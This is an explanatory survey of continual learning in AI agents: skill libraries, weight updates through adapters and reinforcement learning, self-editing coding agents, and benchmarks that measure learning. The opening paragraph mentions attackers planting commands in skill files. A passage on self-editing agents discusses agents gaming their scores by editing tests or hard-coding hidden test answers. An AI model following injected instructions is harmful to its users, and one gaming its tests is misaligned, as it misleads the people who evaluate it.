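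A skill written by someone else can do its advertised job and also contain harmful instructions. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of changing skill libraries, cites evidence that an attacker can use a skill file to give an agent commands its user never intended. Agents tend to trust these files more than ordinary text. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* that one outdated skill can also cause errors in many later tasks. SimSkill runs outside skills on sample tasks before accepting them, which should catch faulty skills more reliably than malicious ones.

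### Finding the right skill in a growing library

A good skill helps only if the agent picks it for the right task. Suppose that the right skill raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, and a wrong one lowers it by 5 because it distracts the agent. If the agent loads one skill for every task and chooses correctly with probability *p*, the average change in points is

20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 5

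The library helps on average only if retrieval is right more than 20 percent of the time (*p* > 0.20). At 50 percent, the average gain is 7.5 points.

The 20 percent threshold can be hard to reach because the library often has no suitable skill. Suppose it has one for 30 percent of tasks, and the search finds it in 60 percent of those cases. The agent then loads the right skill for only 18 percent of all tasks, and the library lowers its average success rate by half a point. If the agent could reject half of the wrong skills without opening them, and still kept all the right ones, the library would instead raise its success rate by about 1.6 points.

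Comparing descriptions is not enough to rule out skills that do not apply. A skill for dividing amounts by 100 looks relevant to a table of prices in Japanese yen, but yen prices have no cents to convert. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore first finds skills with similar descriptions, then checks each one's stated conditions and asks a second model whether the skill applies. The second model judged 29.6 percent of the retrieved skills to be clearly inapplicable. On AlfWorld's household tasks, the agent succeeded 71.9 percent of the time when skills were chosen by similarity alone, 89.1 percent when it also checked the conditions, and 95.3 percent when it used the second model as well.

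A larger library is more likely to contain the right skill, but it also contains more skills that only look right. Li's survey reports that simple searches can get worse as libraries grow. Loading several skills at once can also give an agent conflicting advice. On SkillsBench, tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. The most exhaustive instructions added only 0.7 points. However, these figures compare different tasks, and the tasks with more skills may have been harder to help with.

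Adding skills to a library doesn't always hurt performance. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), a study of robots that practise in simulation, the success rate on 20 long tasks rose from 52.9 to 82.2 percent as the library grew from 0 to 136 skills learned on other tasks. Ma and colleagues report that a rival system, Skill1, scored 97.5 percent on AlfWorld with a full library of 5,000 skills, slightly better than Skill-V with about 200. In SimSkill, an ordinary file search worked well with 150 skills. The quality of the skills and of the search therefore seems to matter more than the number of skills.

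There is less evidence about how well agents choose skills for themselves. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark, notes that most experiments, including SkillsBench, give the agent skills that people have already picked for the task. It compares those with skills the agent has to find in an installed library, and also varies whether the agent has memories from earlier work. Finding a skill does not ensure success, since agents in SkillsBench usually opened the skills provided and many of the remaining failures came after that.

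### Rechecking, repairing and removing skills

Sometimes an agent discovers a fault in a skill only when it reuses the skill in a new setting. While SimSkill was learning to reconstruct traffic from GPS data, it reused an older script for downloading maps. The script failed for places with negative longitudes, such as those in the Americas. The agent fixed the script and corrected its instructions, which also fixed the problem for every other skill that used the script.

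Skill-V checks for faults more systematically. It gives each skill a "contract" that states what the skill is for, when it applies and what the agent should visibly do when following it. After each attempt, the system checks whether the agent met the contract and compares that with the actual result.

- If the attempt met the contract but the task failed, the contract may be too loose.
- If the attempt broke the contract but the task succeeded, the contract may be too strict.

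Suppose a contract requires the sales agent to divide by 100 in every revenue query. The agent then queries a table already in dollars and gets the correct total without dividing. This would violate the contract even though the total is right, which would show that the rule should apply only to columns in cents.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the skill is at fault, since an attempt can succeed or fail for other reasons. Skill-V therefore tests each proposed revision on a stored set of earlier attempts. The revised contract must match the results at least as often as the old one, without rejecting more successful attempts. It must also do at least as well on balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight.

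Without this test, the agent accepted 46 revisions, 9 of which did worse on the stored attempts, and succeeded on 75.0 percent of AlfWorld tasks. With the test, the agent accepted only 10 revisions and succeeded on 95.3 percent. A version that added new skills but never revised old ones succeeded on 68.8 percent, compared with 73.4 percent for a version whose library never changed.

Skill-V also trains the model's weights while the library grows, so these differences don't come from the library alone. To separate the two effects, Ma and colleagues tested the trained model, changing only the skills it could use. It scored 78.6 percent with no skills, 89.0 percent with the initial library and 95.3 percent with the final one. The skills added or revised during training therefore raised the score by about 6 points, much less than the difference between versions.

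Removing a skill is riskier than deleting a note, because other skills may call it. By default, SimSkill checks altered skills against the rest of the library after every ten changes. It merges duplicates, repairs broken links and removes skills that a newer one has fully replaced, redirecting anything that depended on them. EvoLib keeps outdated entries but samples them less often as their average scores fall. Neither system removes a skill just because it is old. This protects a procedure that the sales agent needs only for the annual accounts, but it also leaves rarely used skills in the library, where a search can return them by mistake.

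## Changing the model's weights or the agent's own code

Notes and skills don't change the model, so a lesson works only if the harness retrieves it and the model acts on it. Some researchers therefore train the lesson into the weights. Others keep the weights fixed and let the agent rewrite the harness.

### Why put lessons in the weights

Written lessons take up space in the model's context window, while lessons stored in its weights do not. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, recorded an agent's failures on GAIA, a set of research questions that need web search and other tools. The full records and reflections would have filled the model's context window more than ten times over.

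*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated trading tasks, revising an agent's written skills from experience gave gains similar to those from supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate example answers.

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network can lose old abilities as it learns new ones. Its facts and abilities share many of the same weights. Training on new material adjusts those weights to reduce errors on that material, and nothing in the process preserves what the network learned before. A sales model trained on hundreds of examples of dividing by 100 might start dividing amounts that are already in dollars.

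Researchers first saw this forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. Developers reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new, which makes each update slower and more expensive.

### LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix *W*, LoRA uses

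*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With *B* at 4,000 by 8 and *A* at 8 by 4,000, the adapter has only 64,000, or 0.4 percent as many. Their product is as large as *W*, so the adapter can shift every number in it, but only in the limited patterns that eight columns can express. *B* normally starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

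Removing the adapter restores the original model, but the model can still do worse at old tasks while the adapter is loaded. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

### Test-time training and SEAL

In test-time training, a model adapts its weights to one problem just before answering it. Researchers often try this on ARC puzzles, where a few pairs of grids illustrate a hidden rule and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. The harness rotates and flips the example grids to make more examples, then trains an adapter, usually a temporary one, on the enlarged set. The adapted model then answers the puzzle.

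A person normally designs this recipe. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to design it instead. Their system, SEAL, has one loop inside another.

1. The model reads some new material and writes several "self-edits". A self-edit contains training examples, training settings such as the learning rate, or both.
2. In the inner loop, the harness trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit. If θ is the original set of weights and SE the self-edit, the copy has weights θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.
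3. The harness tests each copy on questions about the material.
4. In the outer loop, the original model trains on the self-edits that produced the best copies, so it becomes more likely to write similar ones.

The outer loop is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Two more common algorithms, GRPO and PPO, proved unstable here.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to learn facts from short passages and then answer questions about them without seeing the passages again. Its self-edits were lists of statements that follow from the passage. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

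| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training the model on the passage alone taught it almost nothing, but training it on restatements of the content helped a lot. Learning to write better restatements added 7.3 points with one passage but only 2.8 with 200.

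In the ARC experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose how to transform the examples and which training settings to use. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent before SEAL training and 0 percent when the model only saw the examples in its context window. But the test used only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5 percent is 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that a human-designed recipe could solve, and that recipe scored 100 percent.

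Zweiger and colleagues then tested forgetting by training the model on one passage after another and retesting it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually as the edits accumulated, but it didn't collapse. The decline isn't surprising, since the reward depended only on the newest passage and so didn't favor edits that preserved old knowledge.

SEAL is also slow, because testing a self-edit requires training and running a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of the passage experiment needed 750 such tests and took about six hours on two H100 chips. Each passage had to come with questions and correct answers, which an agent doing real tasks rarely has.

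### Reinforcement learning with a skill library

In *SkillRL*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed an agent's weights and its skill library together. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, acted as its teacher.

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the harness keeps both successes and failures.
2. The teacher turns the successes into strategies and the failures into short lessons. Some apply to every task, such as checking places the agent hasn't yet visited, and others to one type of task.
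3. The teacher writes examples of how to use these skills, and the agent trains on them.
4. Reinforcement learning begins. The agent makes eight attempts at each task with relevant skills in its prompt, and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts did.
5. At intervals, the teacher reads recent failures from the task types with low success rates and adds or refines skills.

The fourth step uses GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If *R* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, an attempt's "advantage" is

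(*R* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so rare successes have a large influence. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Skills can help by making at least one success more likely.

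The library grew from 55 skills to 100 during training. The table gives success rates on AlfWorld's household tasks and in WebShop, a simulated store.

| Training | AlfWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| GRPO without skills | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| SkillRL | 89.9 | 72.7 |
| SkillRL with a fixed library | 84.4 | 70.3 |
| SkillRL with raw records instead of skills | 61.7 | 50.2 |
| SkillRL without the teacher's examples | 65.2 | 46.5 |

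Xia and colleagues attribute SkillRL's 12.3-point lead over GRPO on AlfWorld to the skills. Their own results make this doubtful, because SkillRL did worse than GRPO alone without the teacher's examples. Those examples may have taught the agent how to do the tasks as well as how to use skills, and plain GRPO had no such help. Ding and colleagues raise a similar problem with this type of training in general, which is that a reward for finishing the task doesn't show whether the skills or the model improved. Testing one trained model with different skill libraries, as Skill-V does, is a better way to separate the two.

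Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised training. Supervised training pushes a model toward text it might never have written itself. Reinforcement learning strengthens things the model already does some of the time, so it may need smaller changes. SkillRL also penalizes the agent as its output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. But that reference is the agent after training on the teacher's examples, so the penalty protects its use of skills more directly than its original abilities.

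SkillRL's results don't settle the question. After training on two question-answering sets, its agent also did better on five others, which shows that its search skills carried over but not whether it lost older abilities. SEAL's forgetting suggests that a reward alone doesn't protect old abilities, at least when the reward ignores old tasks and supervised training changes the weights. A fair comparison would train two copies of a model to the same score on a new task, one with each method, and then measure what each had lost on other tasks.

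### Turning reflections into adapters

Kansal and colleagues' system, Self-Direction, avoids overwriting by giving each lesson its own adapter.

1. The unchanged model attempts a task, and a grader or user reports that it failed.
2. The model reviews the attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of an instruction with a suitable response. No stronger model helps.
3. The harness trains an adapter on these examples. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, this takes about 90 seconds on one H200 chip, and the adapter occupies about 85 megabytes.
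4. The model tries again with the adapter loaded. If it fails, the harness removes the adapter and allows one last attempt.
5. The harness stores the adapter under a description of the task. After a failure on a similar task, it can load this adapter instead of training a new one.

The success rate rose from 38.8 to 55.8 percent on GAIA, from 51.7 to 65.5 percent on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 64.4 to 73.3 percent on Claw-Eval, which simulates office work with email, calendars and other services. But the lower figures come from a single attempt, while Self-Direction allowed up to three. Three attempts without the adapters would have raised the GAIA score by 10.9 points, so the adapters account for about 6 of the 17 points gained there.

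A better test of learning is whether a fix lasts. Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that the original model had failed and gave it three more encounters with each, with two attempts per encounter. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Method | Solved at first encounter | Solved at all three |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retries | 42 | 18 |
| Self-Direction | 52 | 35 |

At the first encounter, the adapters fixed only ten more mistakes than retrying did, but their fixes were much more likely to last. The agent still failed 150 of the 185 tasks at least once. Most of the advantage came from GAIA. On Terminal-Bench, Self-Direction solved seven tasks at all three encounters, compared with six for plain retries.

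Some lessons helped with new tasks. With 28 adapters learned from the easiest GAIA questions, the model's score on 86 harder ones rose from 40.7 to 51.2 percent. Simply giving the model a second try raised it to 43 percent. This is generalization in the sense used earlier, though within a single benchmark.

With separate adapters, the agent has to pick the right one for each task, just as it has to pick the right skill from a library. Loading the wrong adapter made the model do worse than loading none. Putting all the lessons into a single adapter was also less effective. To protect existing abilities, Self-Direction gives every new task to the unchanged model first. The agent therefore uses a lesson only after failing again, and it needs a way to detect that failure. A company that switches models can keep its notes but not its adapters, which are tied to the model they were trained on.

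### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent can also improve by editing its harness. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

The system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats four steps.

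1. **Selection.** The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. **Self-modification.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code.
3. **Testing.** The new agent, or child, attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set.
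4. **Archiving.** The system keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Selection favors agents that score well and have few children. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

1/(1 + *e*^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40 percent and has no children gets about 0.27, so it is more likely to become the next parent despite its lower score. This keeps the search from getting stuck on an early success. Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents.

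After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. Choosing the best of many agents on a small set of tasks made the gain look larger than it was.

The agent learned ordinary engineering techniques, replacing part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and making several attempts and having a model choose the best. These changes also helped on another benchmark and with another model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent with the same model.

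Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so gains in coding skill couldn't improve later edits. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent. Both did worse, but each cost about $10,000 per run on SWE-bench, while the full system cost about $22,000 and took two weeks.

### Later self-editing agents

Later systems changed how the search picks parents and proposes edits. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores each agent by how well all its descendants perform, since a mediocre agent may produce excellent ones. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons across several tasks and lines of agents, whereas earlier systems used one agent's failure on one task. It reached 78.3 percent on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 93.3 percent on Polyglot.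 Those scores are far above the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but the Mendel Gödel Machine used a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the scores alone don't show how much the search contributed.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) made a more controlled comparison between Huxley-Gödel selection and a formula that predicts an edit's value before the edit is run. The formula uses the parent's score and a numerical summary of the code change. Each method used the same number of test runs and was scored on 145 Polyglot tasks that the search had never used. The figures are averages over twelve runs.

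| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 57.4 | 22.0 |
| Best of 96 early edits | 60.6 | 24.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 64.0 | 25.7 |
| Prediction formula | 65.2 | 28.4 |

The searches improved the agents by about 4 to 8 points, and choosing the best early edit alone achieved part of that gain. The starting agent could already run tests and retry once, so it had less room for easy improvements than the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent.

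All these systems follow an improvement procedure that people wrote. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that procedure into the code the agent can edit. The gain on Polyglot was similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but the new system also worked outside programming. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 71 percent, though the zero is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 59 percent after people adapted it to the task by hand, and the difference between 59 and 71 percent was not statistically significant.

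Another experiment tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. The researchers froze improvement procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics, then applied them to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. The original procedure typically produced no improvement in 50 rounds, while the evolved ones produced much better graders. The evolved procedures had gained useful general tools, including a memory that lasted between rounds and a record of each agent's performance. The paper treats this as evidence that such improvements can transfer to new tasks, but not that they speed up without limit.

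### What the systems cannot change

Each system changes some parts of the agent and leaves others to its designers.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Weights, through training data and settings the model writes | Method of updating the weights, test questions |
| SkillRL | Weights and skill library | Training algorithm, teacher model, tests |
| Self-Direction | Library of adapters | Original weights, method of training and choosing adapters |
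| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model's weights, tests, selection rule, procedure for proposing edits |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure for proposing edits | Model's weights, tests, selection rule in the main experiments |

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or changes the harness. SEAL restricts self-edits because the full range of programs would be too large to search and test.

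Fixed tests also prevent an agent from raising its score by editing the tests instead of getting better. But the search still keeps whatever scores well, even if it makes the agent less safe in ways the test doesn't measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine's o1 step also had access to the hidden tests for the tasks it diagnosed, so it could have proposed edits that hard-coded the answers. The researchers checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

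## How learning is measured separately from ability

A high score shows that an agent is good at a task, but not that it learned to be. Lenton and colleagues ran the model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 120 levels of simple puzzle games, in which the same games kept returning with new layouts. The model alone solved 25.8 percent of the levels. It solved 65.8 percent in a harness that could keep notes from one level to the next, and the same percentage when the researchers wiped the harness's memory before every level. Keeping notes between levels therefore did not raise the score, and the improvement came from the rest of the harness.

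### What a sound test needs

Comparing an agent's early tasks with its later ones doesn't reliably measure learning, because the later ones may be harder or easier. In another experiment by Lenton and colleagues, models that kept nothing between puzzles used 3 to 16 percentage points more of their budget on returning puzzles than on new ones. They had nothing to forget, so the returning puzzles must have been harder. Comparing the agent with a reset baseline avoids this problem, since both do exactly the same tasks.

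Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference between the two the gain. If *r*ₜ is the agent's score on task *t* with its memory and *r*⁰ₜ is its score with the memory wiped, then

*g*ₜ = *r*ₜ − *r*⁰ₜ

To compare agents that start at different levels, they divide the average gain by the room each agent had for improvement:

normalized gain = (average *r* − average *r*⁰) / (maximum score − average *r*⁰)

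Suppose a strong agent scores 0.90 with its memory and 0.88 without it, while a weak one scores 0.60 and 0.40. The strong agent gained 0.02 of a possible 0.12, or about 17 percent. The weak agent gained 0.20 of a possible 0.60, or about 33 percent, so it learned more even though it still scores much lower.

A second control is to let the agent learn and then block its access to what it saved. Lin and colleagues did this with their trading tasks. On unseen tasks similar to the practice ones, an agent using the skill-learning method SkillBoost scored 1.60 points higher than an agent that learned nothing. Blocking its skills lowered its score across all the unseen tasks by 1.24 points. An agent using another method, SkillOpt, beat the non-learning agent by 0.76 points on the similar tasks, but blocking its skills barely changed its score across all the unseen tasks, so there is little sign that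 the skills helped.

If a test reuses tasks the agent has already seen, they need new inputs so that the agent can't just repeat a stored answer. In a test on unseen tasks, the agent's memory has to stay frozen so that it can't use what it learns from one question on the next.

Both agents should also get the same amount of computation, because writing and reading notes uses some of it. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) gave a plain web agent 15 steps per task instead of 10 and trimmed the page descriptions it had to read. According to *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers test skills, this agent matched or beat three memory and skill methods in overall success on WebArena's simulated websites, often with fewer tokens. The budgets were only roughly equal, because a limit on steps doesn't fix the number of tokens. Still,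 in a separate test of the two changes, the extra steps accounted for most of the improvement in success.

Some memory systems beat a plain agent that is given more steps. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that compares several attempts at the same task before saving a lesson. On WebArena, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 64.2 percent of the time without memory, 65.1 percent with a higher step limit, and 72.9 percent with Hippo. ReasoningBank, one of the memory designs described earlier, reached 64.4 percent. The paper also recommends plain retries as a baseline.

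Finally, an agent's score can vary between runs even when it has learned nothing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Some variation remained even when the models were set to choose their most likely output each time. A rise from 31 to 33 percent after learning could therefore be luck.

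Results on individual problems varied even more. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 percent in all five.

### Forward and backward transfer

A reset baseline measures the overall effect of an agent's experience. To see how each task affects the others, researchers often use two measures from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After the agent learns each task in a sequence, the tester freezes it and scores it on every task, including those still to come. Let *R*(*i*, *j*) be its score on task *j* after it has learned task *i*, and let *b*(*j*) be its score on task *j* before it has learned anything. With *T* tasks in all,

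backward transfer = the average of *R*(*T*, *i*) − *R*(*i*, *i*), for *i* from 1 to *T* − 1

forward transfer = the average of *R*(*i* − 1, *i*) − *b*(*i*), for *i* from 2 to *T*

Backward transfer compares the final score on each task with the score just after the agent learned it. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later tasks improved earlier skills. Forward transfer measures how much earlier tasks help with the next one before the agent has practised it.

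Suppose the sales agent learns to report revenue, then refunds, then freight charges, with these scores:

| | Revenue | Refunds | Freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| After learning revenue | 80 | 35 | 20 |
| After learning refunds | 70 | 75 | 30 |
| After learning freight | 65 | 70 | 85 |

Learning about revenue raised the agent's refunds score from 30 to 35, and its freight score had risen from 20 to 30 by the time it reached that task. Forward transfer is the average of these two gains, 7.5 points. The revenue score fell from 80 to 65 and the refunds score from 75 to 70, so backward transfer is the average change, −10 points. The final average score of 73.3 shows neither effect.

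Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used these measures on networks that learned to read handwritten digits, with the digits rotated by a different angle in each of 20 tasks. An ordinary network that went through each task's examples five times ended with an average accuracy of 43 percent and a backward transfer of −40 points. Their method keeps some old examples and adjusts any weight change that would increase the errors on them. It reached an average accuracy of 89 percent and a backward transfer of −2 points.

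In the original formula, *b* is the score of a network with random weights, which makes little sense for a language model that can do many tasks from the start. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) allows any reference model instead, and for an agent the natural choice is its reset baseline. The paper also reverses the sign of backward transfer so that a larger number means more forgetting, so comparing results from different studies requires checking which sign each one uses.

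### A puzzle with a price on feedback

Both measures assume that the agent finishes one task before starting the next, but in real work, tasks often recur at irregular intervals. Lenton and colleagues designed the Continual-ARC benchmark for this situation. It uses the same kind of ARC grid puzzles as the SEAL experiment. François Chollet created ARC to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, so facts a model learned in training help it less.

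In this version, the agent receives an input grid and has to produce the output, but it starts with no examples of the hidden rule. When it submits an answer, it finds out only whether the answer is correct. It can also ask for a demonstration, which is another input grid with its correct output.

Each wrong answer adds 1 penalty point, and so does each demonstration the agent requests. The agent can give up to eight wrong answers and request up to eight demonstrations, so the maximum penalty is 16 points. If it never finds the answer, it receives all 16, however few demonstrations it used. An agent that requests three demonstrations and gives one wrong answer before solving the puzzle receives 4 points, or 25 percent of the maximum. An agent that remembers the rule can answer immediately and receive no penalty.

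The agent also sees a label that identifies the task, because the grid alone may not be enough to identify it. One grid is a valid input both for a rule that draws diagonal lines from colored cells and for a rule that arranges four rotated copies of the grid. The benchmark gives the tasks new labels in every run, so an agent can't use the label to look up a published solution.

The main sequence, or stream, has 200 puzzles from 25 tasks. Each task comes up eight times, always with a new grid. Up to four tasks are active at once, and new ones keep arriving until about halfway through. A task may come up several times in quick succession and then disappear. The typical gap between visits is 5 puzzles, but the longest is 141. Every puzzle begins a new conversation, and the agent learns whether its last answer was right before it decides what to save. The agent is told in its instructions that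 tasks will return.

After the stream, the researchers freeze the agent, so it starts every test puzzle with the same knowledge it had when the stream ended. They give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. The first measures memorization, using four new grids for each of the 25 familiar tasks. The second measures generalization, using 100 tasks that were never in the stream. The agent takes each test four times to reduce the effect of luck.

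### Calculating how much an agent learned

Let *U* be the average percentage of the budget that the agent used on the stream, and *U*₀ the percentage used by its reset baseline. No memory can help with a task the agent has never met, so the calculation also needs *U**, the spending of an agent with perfect memory. This imaginary agent pays as much as the reset baseline the first time it meets each task and nothing when the task returns. The share learned is

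*L* = (*U*₀ − *U*) / (*U*₀ − *U**)

Suppose the reset baseline spends 50 percent of the budget, perfect memory would spend 20 percent, and the agent spends 38 percent. Then

*L* = (50 − 38) / (50 − 20) = 12/30 = 0.4

The agent saved 12 of the 30 points that memory could have saved. An agent that learned nothing would score 0, and one that did worse than its reset baseline would score below 0. Tasks return less often in this example than in the actual stream. Only 25 of the 200 puzzles in that stream are new to the agent, so an agent with perfect memory could use at most 12.5 percent of the budget.

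The two final tests use a simpler formula:

*S* = (*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀

Here *U* and *U*₀ are the budgets used on the test. If the reset baseline used 50 percent and the agent used 30 percent, the agent used 40 percent less than the baseline, so *S* = 0.4.

### What the agents learned

In their main experiments, Lenton and colleagues ran two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, in a harness called prime-agent. They first used the harness as supplied, then added explicit guidance to write a program for each task, test it on the demonstrations, save it, and run it when the task appeared again.

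For comparison, they built two simpler systems without an agent harness. One stores the demonstrations it has paid for and shows them to the model again for free. The other, a program library, saves a program for each task and runs it automatically when the task comes up again. The table gives *S*, the share of the reset baseline's spending that each method saved.

| Method | Qwen, familiar tasks | Qwen, unseen tasks | GLM, familiar tasks | GLM, unseen tasks |
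|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness as supplied | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Harness with guidance | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Stored demonstrations | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Program library | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Training Qwen's weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

As supplied, the harness saved less than a system that only stored old demonstrations. Guidance greatly improved GLM's results on familiar tasks. It also helped GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model that the researchers tested at high reasoning effort in the prime-agent, hermes-agent and OpenClaw harnesses. GPT-6 Luna saved nothing measurable in any harness as supplied, but it saved between 0.62 and 0.72 with guidance.

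On unseen tasks, only the trained weights produced a clear gain. A few harness results for GPT-6 Luna were positive, but with so many comparisons, they could be due to chance. Some were clearly negative. At medium effort, hermes-agent as supplied spent 21 percent more on unseen tasks than its reset baseline.

GLM's results with the harness as supplied show why a learning experiment needs more than one run. When the researchers repeated the whole stream from scratch, the savings on familiar tasks were 0.12, 0.29 and 0.37. Repeating only the final tests couldn't have revealed this variation, because every attempt starts from the same notes. Over the three runs and many extra tests, GLM also saved 0.08 on unseen tasks, so the harness helped it generalize a little, but the effect was too small to see in the first run.

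### Why the harnesses remembered so little

GLM saved plenty of notes (106) in prime-agent, the framework in Lorica's example. But prime-agent chose which notes to show before the model had seen the puzzle, and it loaded the right rule on only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned. On those 40 returns, GLM solved every puzzle and used 10.6 percent of the budget. On the other 114, it used 23.7 percent, nearly as much as the 24.7 percent that the reset baseline used on returning puzzles.

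The problem was different with GPT-6 Luna. In prime-agent, a note lasts beyond the current conversation only if the agent marks it as global, and GPT-6 Luna never did. In hermes-agent, the model loaded its saved skills on almost every return, but most of them contained general advice about solving puzzles. OpenClaw's hourly consolidation step kept a memory permanently only after the agent had repeatedly searched for it, which never happened.

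In prime-agent, asking GPT-6 Luna to save anything that might help with later puzzles raised its savings on familiar tasks to 0.42. In OpenClaw, the model responded to the same request by writing dozens of notes named after particular tasks, which it almost never opened. The guidance worked better than the request, partly because it told the agent where to look for the right program as well as what to save.

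Qwen couldn't follow this guidance well enough to benefit, so the researchers had GLM play the stream and write the notes for Qwen. With guidance for both models, Qwen saved 0.34 on familiar tasks. When the researchers put all 71 of GLM's saved files directly into Qwen's prompt, the figure rose to 0.64, about as much as weight training achieved. Much of the difficulty had been finding and opening the right file. Even with all the files in its prompt, Qwen saved only 0.02 on unseen tasks, no more than chance.

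A program that solves one puzzle won't solve a puzzle with a different rule, but parts of it might be reusable. The published programs that generate the 25 tasks are built from shared functions, such as ones for filling cells and moving objects. The researchers asked GLM to save small functions like these and combine them. By the end it had stored 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs were just a single call to a function that solved one whole task. Only one function appeared in two programs.

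GLM then received the original functions directly, but it used them in fewer than a tenth of the test puzzles, with no measurable savings. The scoring may partly explain this, because it counts the demonstrations an agent needs to discover the rule of an unseen task. Better functions can't replace those demonstrations, which made up most of GLM's counted usage on unseen tasks.

### What training the weights achieved

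To train the weights, the researchers used DAgger. Qwen plays the puzzles, and GLM writes the reply it would have given at each point Qwen reaches. Qwen then trains a LoRA adapter to imitate those replies. As in SCoRe, Qwen learns to correct its own mistakes. Training continues throughout the stream and keeps using the old games, and the researchers found no measurable forgetting.

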